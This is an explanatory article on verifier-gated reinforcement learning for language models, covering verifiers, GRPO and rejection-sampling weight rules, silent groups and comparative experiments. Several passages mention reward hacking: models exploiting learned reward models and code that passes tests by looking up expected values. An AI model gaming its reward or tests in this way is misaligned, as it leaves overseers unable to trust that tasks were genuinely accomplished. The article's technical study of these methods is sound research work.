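# Verifier-gated learning signals in language model training

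## Verifiers, outcomes and how a language model learns from them

Verifier-gated training is a family of methods for improving a language model on tasks whose results a machine can check. The model attempts a task many times, and a verifier judges the outcome of each attempt, such as a final number, a program's test results or a factual claim. The verifier is a program or a separate model. The verdict determines how much that attempt changes the model, and in which direction. Developers use these methods mainly for mathematics and programming. Training of this kind produced the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, which write out long working before they answer.

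### How a gradient step changes an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write an answer it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token. A product of several hundred such factors is minute, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

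log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The answer's probability is the product of these, 0.36, and its log-probability is about −1.02. A log-probability closer to zero means the answer is more likely.

Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) from which it computes these probabilities. The gradient ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the answer's log-probability fastest. One gradient step moves the parameters by

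η · w · ∇ log p(y | x)

where η is a small positive step size and w is a weight attached to the answer. To a first approximation, the step changes the answer's log-probability by η · w times the squared length of the gradient. A squared length cannot be negative, so the sign of w settles the matter: a positive weight makes the answer likelier, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a weight of zero leaves the parameters where they were. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, builds his account of reinforcement learning on the same product of a direction and a score.

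A training step that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. All the probabilities add up to one, so when one answer's probability rises, the combined probability of the rest falls. The model also uses the same parameters for every answer, so a step that favours one way of multiplying two numbers tends to favour it on other problems too. This makes training useful on new problems, but it spreads bad methods as readily as good ones.

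In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, somebody supplies the text and every example gets w = 1. As Lambert explains, the usual code leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write responses rather than predict users' questions. The procedure doesn't test whether a response is right, because whoever chose the examples has already judged that.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains the model on text it has just written itself, so the updates have a systematic direction only if the weight w differs between attempts. If a model samples answers to a prompt and imitates every one with w = 1, the average step over many samples is the sum of p(y) · ∇ log p(y) over all answers. This equals the sum of ∇p(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. A finite number of samples will still move the parameters, but only at random.

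According to Lambert, ordinary fine-tuning makes one or two passes over the data, while reinforcement learning against a checker can make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems. The model generates new attempts on each pass.

### Kinds of verifier

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort verifiers by what they compare a response with. The simplest are answer checkers, which extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the model writes 77 inside a box. A short pattern-matching rule extracts the number, and the reward is 1 because it equals the stored answer. Real checkers need more care, since a plain string comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

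For code, the verifier runs the program. If a model has to write a Fibonacci function, the verifier might test that the function returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. Under the most common rule, the reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit for each test passed. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A function that merely looked up those three values would pass too, so a failure is much stronger evidence that the code is wrong than a pass is that it is right.

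Proof checkers such as Lean, a language for machine-readable mathematics, leave less room for error because they accept a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. But Gupta and Joshi note that Lean cannot check whether the formal statement captures the intended problem.

For the many tasks that have no exact check, a language model can act as the judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the basic form, in which a prompt asks the model whether a response satisfies the instruction, yes or no. A single verdict on a complicated request discards a lot of information, so the same paper also has the judge go through a checklist. If a request has three requirements, such as avoiding the word "travel", a response that meets two of them earns 2/3 instead of nothing. However, this means that incomplete responses now earn reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a rubric, a more elaborate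 list that gives positive weights to things a response should do and negative weights to things it should avoid.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of an attempt, whereas the verifiers described so far mostly check the end. Developers typically train this learned model on solutions with a label of correct, neutral or incorrect at the end of each step. Given the primes problem, a PRM would score each addition separately and could mark "17 + 11 = 29" as wrong regardless of the final number in the box. Lambert adds that such labels describe the step itself, which is not quite the same as whether the solution is heading toward the correct answer.

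### One problem, four answers

A gate is the rule that sets the weight w based on the verifier's verdict. For example, a model might write four answers to the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", whose correct answer is 408. An answer checker compares only the final number in each answer with 408.

| Answer | Working | Final number | Verdict | w: plain imitation | w: mask | w: signed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
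| A | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68 | 408 | pass | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 17 × 20 = 350; 17 × 4 = 58 | 408 | pass | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58 | 398 | fail | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Rounds 24 up to 25 and never corrects | 425 | fail | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Plain imitation ignores the verdict. All four answers change the model, each toward itself, and over many such draws the changes cancel.

A mask is a gate that sets the loss or gradient to zero. (The loss is the quantity that training minimises, in this case −w · log p(y | x).) Here the mask covers whole answers, but it can also cover some tokens of an answer or some of the model's parameters. Only A and B now change the model, and C and D lose probability only because A and B gain it. Sampling answers, keeping the ones that pass and training the model to imitate them amounts to applying this gate. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain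 in *STaR* that the reward multiplies the gradient, so a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones removes the wrong answers from the sum.

With a signed weight, all four answers change the model, and the training step makes C and D less likely. It lowers the probability of everything in C, including the correct first line, 17 × 20 = 340. The values in the table come from a common rule that compares each answer's score with the average of its group.

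Both of B's multiplications are wrong, but the errors happen to cancel, so B receives the same weight as A under either gate. If the aim was the right number, the verifier made no mistake. Gupta and Joshi point out that the designer has already made a choice here, since anyone who wants the reward to track sound reasoning has to count B's pass as a verifier error, even though 408 is right. A process reward model might have caught B, but using one would replace a comparison of two numbers with a fallible learned model.

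### What a gate is not

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which contributed much to the original ChatGPT, also multiplies a gradient by a score, but the score comes from a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In the standard form, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because only the difference between the scores matters, adding five to every score would not change the predictions. A score by itself therefore does not mean "good enough", whereas a verifier's pass means that the outcome met the criterion.

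Model judges make the distinction between verifiers and preference models less clear, since they are learned models too. They still differ from preference models because they assess whether a response meets a stated requirement rather than which of two responses people would like better.

The practical case for verdicts over preferences is that verdicts are less prone to reward hacking, which means gaining reward without accomplishing the intended task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, argues that flattery has no effect on a program that runs tests, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because it had seen them succumb to reward hacking in large-scale runs. For the same reason, it used preference scores for general requests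 only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a project of openly documented training recipes, adding a preference model's scores to the verdicts gave worse results on school mathematics than using the verdicts alone. Preference models remain useful for open-ended helpfulness, where there is no test to run.

A verifier's verdict can be wrong in two ways. It can accept an incorrect solution (an accepted error) or reject a correct one (a rejected success), as when a checker cannot match "1/2" with "0.5". Under a signed weight, a rejected success teaches the model to avoid a right answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that training against a deterministic verifier can fail only when the model finds solutions that pass without being correct, which leaves out rejected successes.

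A gate also differs from checking answers after training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers, a scorer ranks them and the user receives the top one. Lambert stresses that this leaves the model itself unchanged. A model that writes 398 a quarter of the time will keep doing so, and every use requires generating N answers and running the scorer. A gate checks answers during training. Afterwards the model answers without the verifier and keeps the habits it learned through the gate, including B's.

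### From STaR to common practice

Taking gradient steps according to whether an answer is correct is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, but applying it to general-purpose language models was new. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, write out its reasoning on thousands of questions, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. It scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, against 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that had been trained to answer directly. In November 2024 *Tulu 3* named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the original name was "RL with Ground Truth rewards", which fits poorly where a checking function can accept many different solutions. The recipe gave a fixed reward for a correct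 answer and nothing otherwise, on about 30,000 prompts. Its gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the eight-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the seventy-billion one stayed at 93.5%. OpenAI had by then shown o1, the first prominent reasoning model, without publishing its full recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* followed in January 2025, described its method openly and reported a far larger effect. Its first-stage experiment, R1-Zero, sampled 16 answers per question and rewarded only a correct final answer and a prescribed layout, with no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Gupta and Joshi report that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models, and Lambert describes recipes of 2026 in which developers first train separate specialists, with extensive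 reinforcement learning for each domain, and then merge their skills into one model.

R1-Zero's jump shows that a verdict on the final answer alone can improve a model a lot, even though the multiplication example shows that such a verdict contains little information. This raises three questions. The first is what the verdict reinforces, since one number raises or lowers everything in an answer, including both sound steps and lucky mistakes. The second is what it misses, either because the verifier errs or because something important isn't part of the outcome. The third is whether to apply the check to the data before training, in the weight on each attempt, or to the finished answers.

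## The verdict as a weight on the gradient

The weights of +1 and −1 in the multiplication example apply only when exactly half of the answers pass. When fewer pass, the same rule gives each success more weight and each failure less. For G answers y₁ to y_G to a prompt x, the methods compared here take a step of the form

η · (1/G) · Σ wᵢ · ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

and they differ in how they turn verdicts into the weights wᵢ. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calls wᵢ the gradient coefficient and uses it to compare imitation, filtering and reinforcement learning in one table. Most other papers call it the advantage. The analysis below covers the first step on freshly sampled answers. Trainers often reuse a batch for several steps and limit how far each can move the model. Many also add a KL term, a penalty for drifting away from a reference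 model.

### From a pass or a fail to a weight

Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let p, written without brackets, be the model's current success rate on the prompt, meaning the probability that a new answer passes.

The oldest rule, REINFORCE, uses the reward itself as the weight, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) object in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that this ignores wrong answers and gives noisy updates. The noise is easiest to see on a prompt that the model always solves, where every answer gets a weight of 1 and the update is as random as in plain imitation.

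Mean-centring removes this noise by subtracting the success rate p from each reward, which leaves 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure. On the prompt that the model always solves, the weights are now zero. Since p is unknown, the trainer estimates it with the share of the group that passed, including the answer being scored. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, compared with averaging only the other answers, including this one multiplies every weight by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. For a group of eight the factor is 7/8, and a slightly larger step size makes up for it.

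GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Dividing 1 − p and −p by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), gives √((1−p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1−p)) for a failure.

A fourth rule averages the gradient over only the successes. It divides by the number of successes instead of by G, which is equivalent to weighting each success by 1/p and each failure by 0. This is an online method related to rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains the model to imitate only the accepted answers.

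If two of the eight answers in a group are correct, the estimate of p is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

| Rule | Each of the 2 successes | Each of the 6 failures | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean-centring | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Average over successes | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Weights that sum to zero are useful when answers share text. If all eight answers open with the same sentence, its gradient is the same in each, so the GRPO weights cancel it exactly. Under REINFORCE, the two successes make that sentence more likely, even though the six failures also contain it.

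Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO step for one prompt equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average gradient of the successes and the average gradient of the failures. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.43. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the factor is the variance, about 0.19. Some recent work, such as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), omits this division.

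### What each rule maximises

These choices look like bookkeeping, but they change what the training aims at. Take the sum of p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y | x) over all passing answers. It equals the sum of ∇p(y | x), which is ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The same sum over failing answers is −∇p, because the chances of passing and failing add up to one. If successes get weight a and failures get weight b, the average step is therefore

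(a − b) · ∇p

On average, only the difference between the weights on correct and incorrect responses affects the gradient. For REINFORCE it is 1 − 0, and for mean-centring it is (1 − p) − (−p), which is also 1. Both rules therefore follow the gradient of p, and centring only reduces the noise in the estimate. For GRPO the difference is 1/√(p(1−p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. For the average over successes it is 1/p, the derivative of log p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, identify these functions of p, averaged over prompts, as the objectives that the methods approximately maximise. The differences determine how much weight each rule gives to a small gain in the success rate on a hard, a middling and an easy prompt.

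| Rule | Maximises | Factor at p = 0.05 | at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, mean-centring | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Average over successes | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |

The last two rows assume very large groups. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with groups of G answers, the factor 1/p becomes (1 − (1 − p)^G)/p. For p = 0.05 and G = 8 this is 6.7 instead of 20, because most such groups contain no success to average over. GRPO's factor also shrinks; Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight gets only 54% of the large-group update on a prompt with p = 0.05.

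The factor in the table favours the hardest and easiest prompts under GRPO, but it multiplies ∇p, which is small at those extremes, where nearly all the answers agree. Dividing by the standard deviation makes up for only part of this. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates that the absolute weights in a GRPO group add up to 2G√(p(1−p)), which is largest at p = 0.5. With eight answers, the total is 8 when four pass, 6.9 when two pass and 5.3 when one passes. If the contrast between successes and failures is equally large, a group with one success in eight gets 66% of the update of an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% under mean-centring.

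Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on real problems using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, 24.7% of GRPO's total update would come from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 13.9% without the division. In a simulation with groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, at 17.0% against 14.3%. GRPO still raised the hardest quarter of the simulated prompts to an average success rate of 0.99, while mean-centring reached 0.88. Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not affect another.

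Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain p. All of them rise with p, and a sufficiently flexible model maximises any of them by always answering correctly. The choice of objective changes the goal only when the model has to do worse on one prompt to do better on another.

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) gives an example of this trade-off. Suppose the answer is A for 70% of problems and B for the other 30%, but the model can't yet tell the two kinds apart, so it must answer A with the same probability q on all of them. The average success rate is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so a model that maximises p stops answering B altogether. The average of log p is highest at q = 0.7, which keeps B available in case the model later learns the distinction. GRPO's objective is also highest at q = 1, because arcsin √(1−q) equals π/2 − arcsin √q, which makes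 the average a constant plus a positive multiple of arcsin √q. GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts doesn't keep B available, because its equally large extra weight on easy prompts has the opposite effect.

Fan's measurements fit this account, though they come from a small model. After 150 GRPO steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 51.4% of MATH-500 problems in a single attempt, up from 38.8%. The share it solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 83.6%.

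There is some evidence that log p does better in practice. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the average over successes, with a baseline subtracted. This would give weights of 3 and −1 in the eight-answer group. Single-answer accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better on four mathematics benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, the chance of at least one success in many attempts was also higher than for both the GRPO-trained model and the untrained one. On school word problems, however, a much smaller model improved faster at first with GRPO, and the new objective overtook GRPO only after about 30 passes over the data.

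GRPO's weighting also has theoretical support. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of learning on one prompt with a fixed total weight, GRPO's weighting reaches a target success rate in the fewest updates. The proof doesn't cover the competition between prompts in Fan's example.

### Silent groups

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the average and every GRPO weight is zero. Such a group is silent. Each answer passes independently with probability p, so all G pass with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a silent group is

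p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each answer passes with probability p = 0.5, the chance that all G = 8 answers in a group get the same verdict is 2/256, or 0.8%. For a hard prompt with p = 0.05, the chance is 66.3%, almost all of it from groups in which every answer fails. About two-thirds of the groups for the hard prompt therefore produce no reward-driven learning.

For Big-Math, the formula gives 44% silent groups at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. In 64 attempts per problem, Llama-3.1-8B solved 11% of the problems either every time or never, and Bay and Yearick treat these as silent at any group size. The share is larger on harder problems. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got no reward at all on 45.6% of prompts from MATH and 82.9% from the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO training lowered the DAPO-MATH figure only to 78.2%, and a seven-billion-parameter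 model started at 79.2%. They add that if the trainer uses a KL term, it still acts on silent groups. The term pulls the model back toward its reference version, with no signal from the verdicts to counter it. Their remedy is to use a process reward model when every answer in a group fails.

GRPO therefore automatically selects prompts as well as answers. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that this selection is nearly all-or-nothing. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the squared weights add up to the same total in every mixed group, whether one answer passes or four. The expected total for a prompt is then proportional to its chance of producing a mixed group, which for G = 8 is 34% at p = 0.05 and over 99% at p = 0.5.

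The selection of prompts changes as the model learns. A prompt that is too hard contributes nothing to the gradient until an answer succeeds, contributes while results are mixed, and stops contributing once the model has mastered it. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the share of prompts contributing nothing rose toward one for this reason. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts and keeps only the groups with mixed results. It learned fastest in the simulation but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Larger groups also help, though the size needed depends on the prompt's difficulty. To get 95% of the large-group update, a prompt with p = 0.5 needs 11 answers and one with p = 0.05 needs 69.

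A mixed group can still leave out something valuable. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, consider a rare correct approach that appears with probability τ. They calculate the chance that a group is mixed and yet doesn't contain it:

(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, this probability is 45% with two answers, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. Groups of two often produce no update and so do little harm, while groups of 32 usually include the rare approach. With groups of eight, a common size, the update often strengthens the usual solutions but not the rare one, which can then become less likely even as the overall success rate rises. Plyusov and colleagues reduce the weight of groups in which many answers pass. With groups of eight, this raised the share of mathematics problems that a seven-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 attempts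 from 64.1% to 70.3%.

### Masking a failure, penalising it or removing it

A mask ignores failed answers, whereas a negative weight makes them less likely. Averaged over fresh samples, however, both move the model in the same direction on a given prompt, and the choice of weights affects how much each prompt counts. The average update for a prompt is (a − b) · ∇p, where a and b are the weights on passing and failing answers and p is the probability of passing.

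Suppose a trainer computes the GRPO weights and then masks every failure. At p = 0.05, a success has a weight of 4.4 and a failure −0.2, so the mask lowers the prompt's factor only from 4.6 to 4.4. At p = 0.95, a success has a weight of 0.2 and a failure −4.4, so the mask lowers the factor from 4.6 to 0.2. Masking failures therefore hardly affects hard prompts but almost eliminates the contribution of easy ones, where most of the signal comes from the rare failures.

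This equivalence depends on sampling answers from the current model. Standard RFT collects answers once and keeps training on them as the model changes, so the averages no longer cancel in the same way. Individual steps also differ, because a few samples give only a rough estimate of the average. The next section covers the differences that experiments have found between RFT and GRPO.

A third option, easy to confuse with masking, is to delete an answer from the group before computing the weights. In the group of eight with two successes, masking one failure after the calculation leaves the other weights unchanged at 1.73 and −0.58. Those weights now add up to +0.58, so text that all the answers share gets a small push upward. Deleting the same failure first leaves two successes in seven, which raises the average reward from 0.25 to 0.29 and gives each success a weight of 1.58 and each remaining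 failure −0.63. Deleting one of the successes instead gives the other success 2.45 and each failure −0.41.

In the extreme case, a filter that keeps only accepted answers deletes all six failures. The two remaining successes have identical rewards, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from its only correct answers. A mask applied after the advantages were calculated would have left both at 1.73.

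*RAGEN-2* (2026) defines filtering during reinforcement learning as a mask applied to the gradients after sampling. According to the paper, dividing the loss by the number of samples kept, instead of the original number, only rescales the gradient. Recomputing the baseline is a bigger change because it alters the balance between successes and failures. Anyone who drops flagged answers during training therefore has to say whether they do so before or after comparing each answer with its group.

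### A softer weight from the reference answer

All of these rules begin with a verdict of 0 or 1. VeriFree, a method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, replaces the verdict with a probability. It was designed for questions in fields such as law or chemistry, where a simple program can't recognise every correct answer. The model writes its reasoning z but no final answer. The trainer appends the reference answer y* from the dataset and computes R = p(y* | x, z), the probability that the model gives to that answer after that reasoning. The basic gradient is the average of

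R · [∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y* | x, z)]

The first term makes reasoning more likely if it leads to the reference answer. The second term, which has the same weight, trains the model to state that answer. In practice, Zhou and colleagues subtract the average R of the other attempts from the weight on the reasoning term, as in mean-centring.

If only one string counts as correct, the average of R is the success rate p, so VeriFree and REINFORCE have the same objective. VeriFree is less noisy. When a piece of reasoning gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, a verifier returns 1 on 30% of draws and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. But VeriFree has no special way of catching bad reasoning. In the multiplication example, the wrong products 350 and 58 still add up to 408, so they would probably get a high R too.

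Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens and compared VeriFree with training that used a separate model to judge whether answers matched. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subject areas, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the model verifier. At 1.7 billion parameters, the scores were nearly equal, at 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the verifier. VeriFree is therefore a reasonable replacement for a model verifier on short answers, though its advantage is small.

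VeriFree is strict about how an answer is worded. If the reference is "8/5", reasoning that leads the model to write "1.6" gets little credit, even though the two are equal. Gupta and Joshi describe this as replacing a model verifier's false positives with the false negatives of exact matching. Adding equivalent answers to the training data improved VeriFree's results only slightly.

Long answers are a more serious obstacle. A reference answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has an overall probability of less than one in a billion, so there is almost no reward to compare. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) found that VeriFree stopped making progress on tasks with long answers, whereas using log p(y* | x, z) as the reward worked for both short and long answers. Zhou and colleagues had warned against the logarithmic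 version because it trains the reference answer at full weight after any reasoning, however poor, and so would teach a model to answer "6" straight after working out that there are 7 apples. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, on short, checkable answers, the log reward gave success rates at least as good as those from 0-or-1 rewards. On long answers, the model's reasoning shrank to very little and stayed short, and the results only matched those of ordinary fine-tuning without any reasoning.

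## Learning from successes only, or from failures too

RFT and GRPO can start from the same prompts and verifier. RFT learns only from accepted answers, while GRPO keeps sampling from the changing model and also learns from failures, which it gives negative weights. Accepted and failed answers push the model in the same direction on average, so the negative weights alone don't obviously give GRPO an advantage. Its advantage might instead come from the fresh samples or from how much influence each prompt has.

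### What one-shot RFT fits

In one-shot RFT, the trainer draws N answers to each prompt from the starting model and never samples again. Let p₀(y | x) be the starting model's probability of an answer, and p₀ its success rate on the prompt. Fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of the accepted answers. That average is highest when the model reproduces the distribution from which they came, which gives an accepted answer the probability

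p₀(y | x) / p₀

and a rejected answer zero. This is the starting model's own distribution, conditioned on acceptance. Suppose the starting model solves 17 × 24 with sound working on 30% of draws, gets 408 through two cancelling errors on 10%, and fails on the other 60%. A perfect fit would use sound working 75% of the time and cancelling errors 25% of the time. The failures would be gone, but the three-to-one ratio between good and bad working would be the same as before.

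Real fine-tuning doesn't fit perfectly, especially on new problems, so the number of examples from each prompt matters. With N draws and an initial solve rate of p₀, an average of N · p₀ answers per prompt are kept. With 192 draws, a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time yields about 182 examples, and one that it solves 5% of the time yields about ten. Easy prompts therefore dominate the training set, although the model has least to learn from them. REINFORCE has the same bias at its first step, but it collects more successes from a hard prompt as the model improves, while one-shot RFT has only the original ten.

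Iterated RFT samples again from the fine-tuned model and repeats the procedure. Because the model fits the training examples only partially, hard prompts that it has partly learned yield more passing answers to train on in the next round. If the fit were perfect, every answer would already pass and a second round would change nothing.

### A controlled comparison

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared the two methods on a synthetic counting task. Each problem gives a range of whole numbers and several filters and transformations to apply, and the answer is a single integer. For example, one problem is to take the multiples of 8 between 3 and 51, square them, reverse their digits and find the median, which is 652 if the lower of the two middle values is used. Chaudhry trained only a small set of parameters added to Qwen3-4B-Base.

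Chaudhry graded each prompt by how many of eight answers from the starting model were correct. The easy set contained 100 prompts with at least six correct answers. The mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard prompts, where hard meant at most one correct answer. The curated set kept the 73 prompts from the mixed set with one to seven correct answers, because these would give GRPO groups containing both correct and incorrect answers. Chaudhry trained a model with each method on each set, using three random seeds.

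Chaudhry took several precautions to keep the comparison fair to RFT. He chose RFT's learning rate and number of passes from a sweep of 27 trial runs, whereas GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work. Both methods had 19,200 sampled answers on the easy and mixed sets. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before any training. A difference counted only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds and had the same sign on a separate set of harder problems.

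| Training | Most probable answer correct | Sampled answer correct | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| RFT, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Iterated RFT, curated | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
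| Random reward, mixed | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |
| Format-only reward, mixed | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |

The first column shows the main measure, for which the model picks the most probable token at every step. GRPO led RFT by 8.4 percentage points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. Only the curated comparison was pre-registered, and in it GRPO sampled 19,200 answers while RFT sampled 14,016. Chaudhry added the other two comparisons after seeing the test results, but in those both methods sampled equally and the gaps were similar, so the extra answers probably don't explain GRPO's lead.

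Easy prompts dominated RFT's data. Of the 7,961 answers it kept from the mixed set, only 595 came from hard prompts, and five prompts supplied none. GRPO gained most on the hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the starting model scored 29%, the RFT models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%.

Two control runs used GRPO on the mixed set with rewards that ignored correctness. A random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%, as one might expect from updates with no systematic direction. The other control, which was format-only, rewarded any answer that finished within the length limit and stated its result explicitly. It didn't improve the accuracy of the most probable answer, but it raised the accuracy of sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than RFT did on any set. RFT's gains in the second column may therefore come from neater formatting. Formatting may also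 explain the transfer to GSM8K, where the format-only model scored 93.2% and the three GRPO models scored between 92.7% and 93.3%. Each control had only one seed.

GRPO also made answers longer, and answers cut off at the limit of 4,352 tokens counted as wrong. Even if every truncated RFT answer had been right and every truncated GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the test problems. On the separate harder set, GRPO's answers reached the limit on 20% to 55% of problems, which is too many to draw a conclusion.

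A bigger limit is that one-shot RFT hardly improved on the starting model, so the gap between it and GRPO is about as large as GRPO's gain. The experiment shows that GRPO beat this recipe on one synthetic task with one small model. A stronger form of filtered imitation might have done much better.

### How much each prompt counts

Chaudhry had predicted that RFT would recover most of GRPO's lead if it trained only on the prompts that are informative for GRPO. RFT instead scored 2.7 points lower on this curated set than on the full mixed set. Re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by almost as much (2.3 points), so curation probably had little effect. GRPO's results were also about the same with and without curation. GRPO was already skipping silent groups, whose share on the mixed set rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end.

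Curation changes the mix of prompts but leaves RFT's bias towards the easy ones. The curated set still had 26 easy prompts and only 14 hard ones, and each still contributed in proportion to its success rate. Limiting the number of accepted answers per prompt would test the bias more directly. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) tried such a limit in *Aletheia*, where they trained models to judge code. Their models read two to five programs and must pick the only fully correct one, so the training verifier can check the choice automatically. They sampled 16 judgements per prompt. A 14-billion-parameter model that imitated every accepted judgement reached 51.2% accuracy, one that imitated at most five per prompt reached 67.2%, and one trained with GRPO reached 80.5%. The limit closed more than half of the gap to GRPO without using failures, which suggests that Chaudhry's RFT would have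 benefited from one too.

In mathematics, the gap between the methods started out much smaller. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with RAFT, a form of RFT that draws new answers from the current model at every iteration. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on prompts from a pool of about 860,000 problems. RAFT averaged 52.3% on three benchmarks. A version that corrected for changes in the model within each iteration and limited the size of each update reached 56.1%, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the improved RAFT scored 27.6% and GRPO scored 28.4%.

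Xiong and colleagues then tested why GRPO outperforms plain REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. Dropping the groups in which every answer failed brought the largest improvement. Dropping the groups in which every answer passed helped little, and so did dividing by the standard deviation. In plain REINFORCE, an all-wrong group pushes the model away from several answers without favouring any alternative. GRPO gives such a group no weight, and accepted-only training excludes it because it contains no correct answers to imitate.

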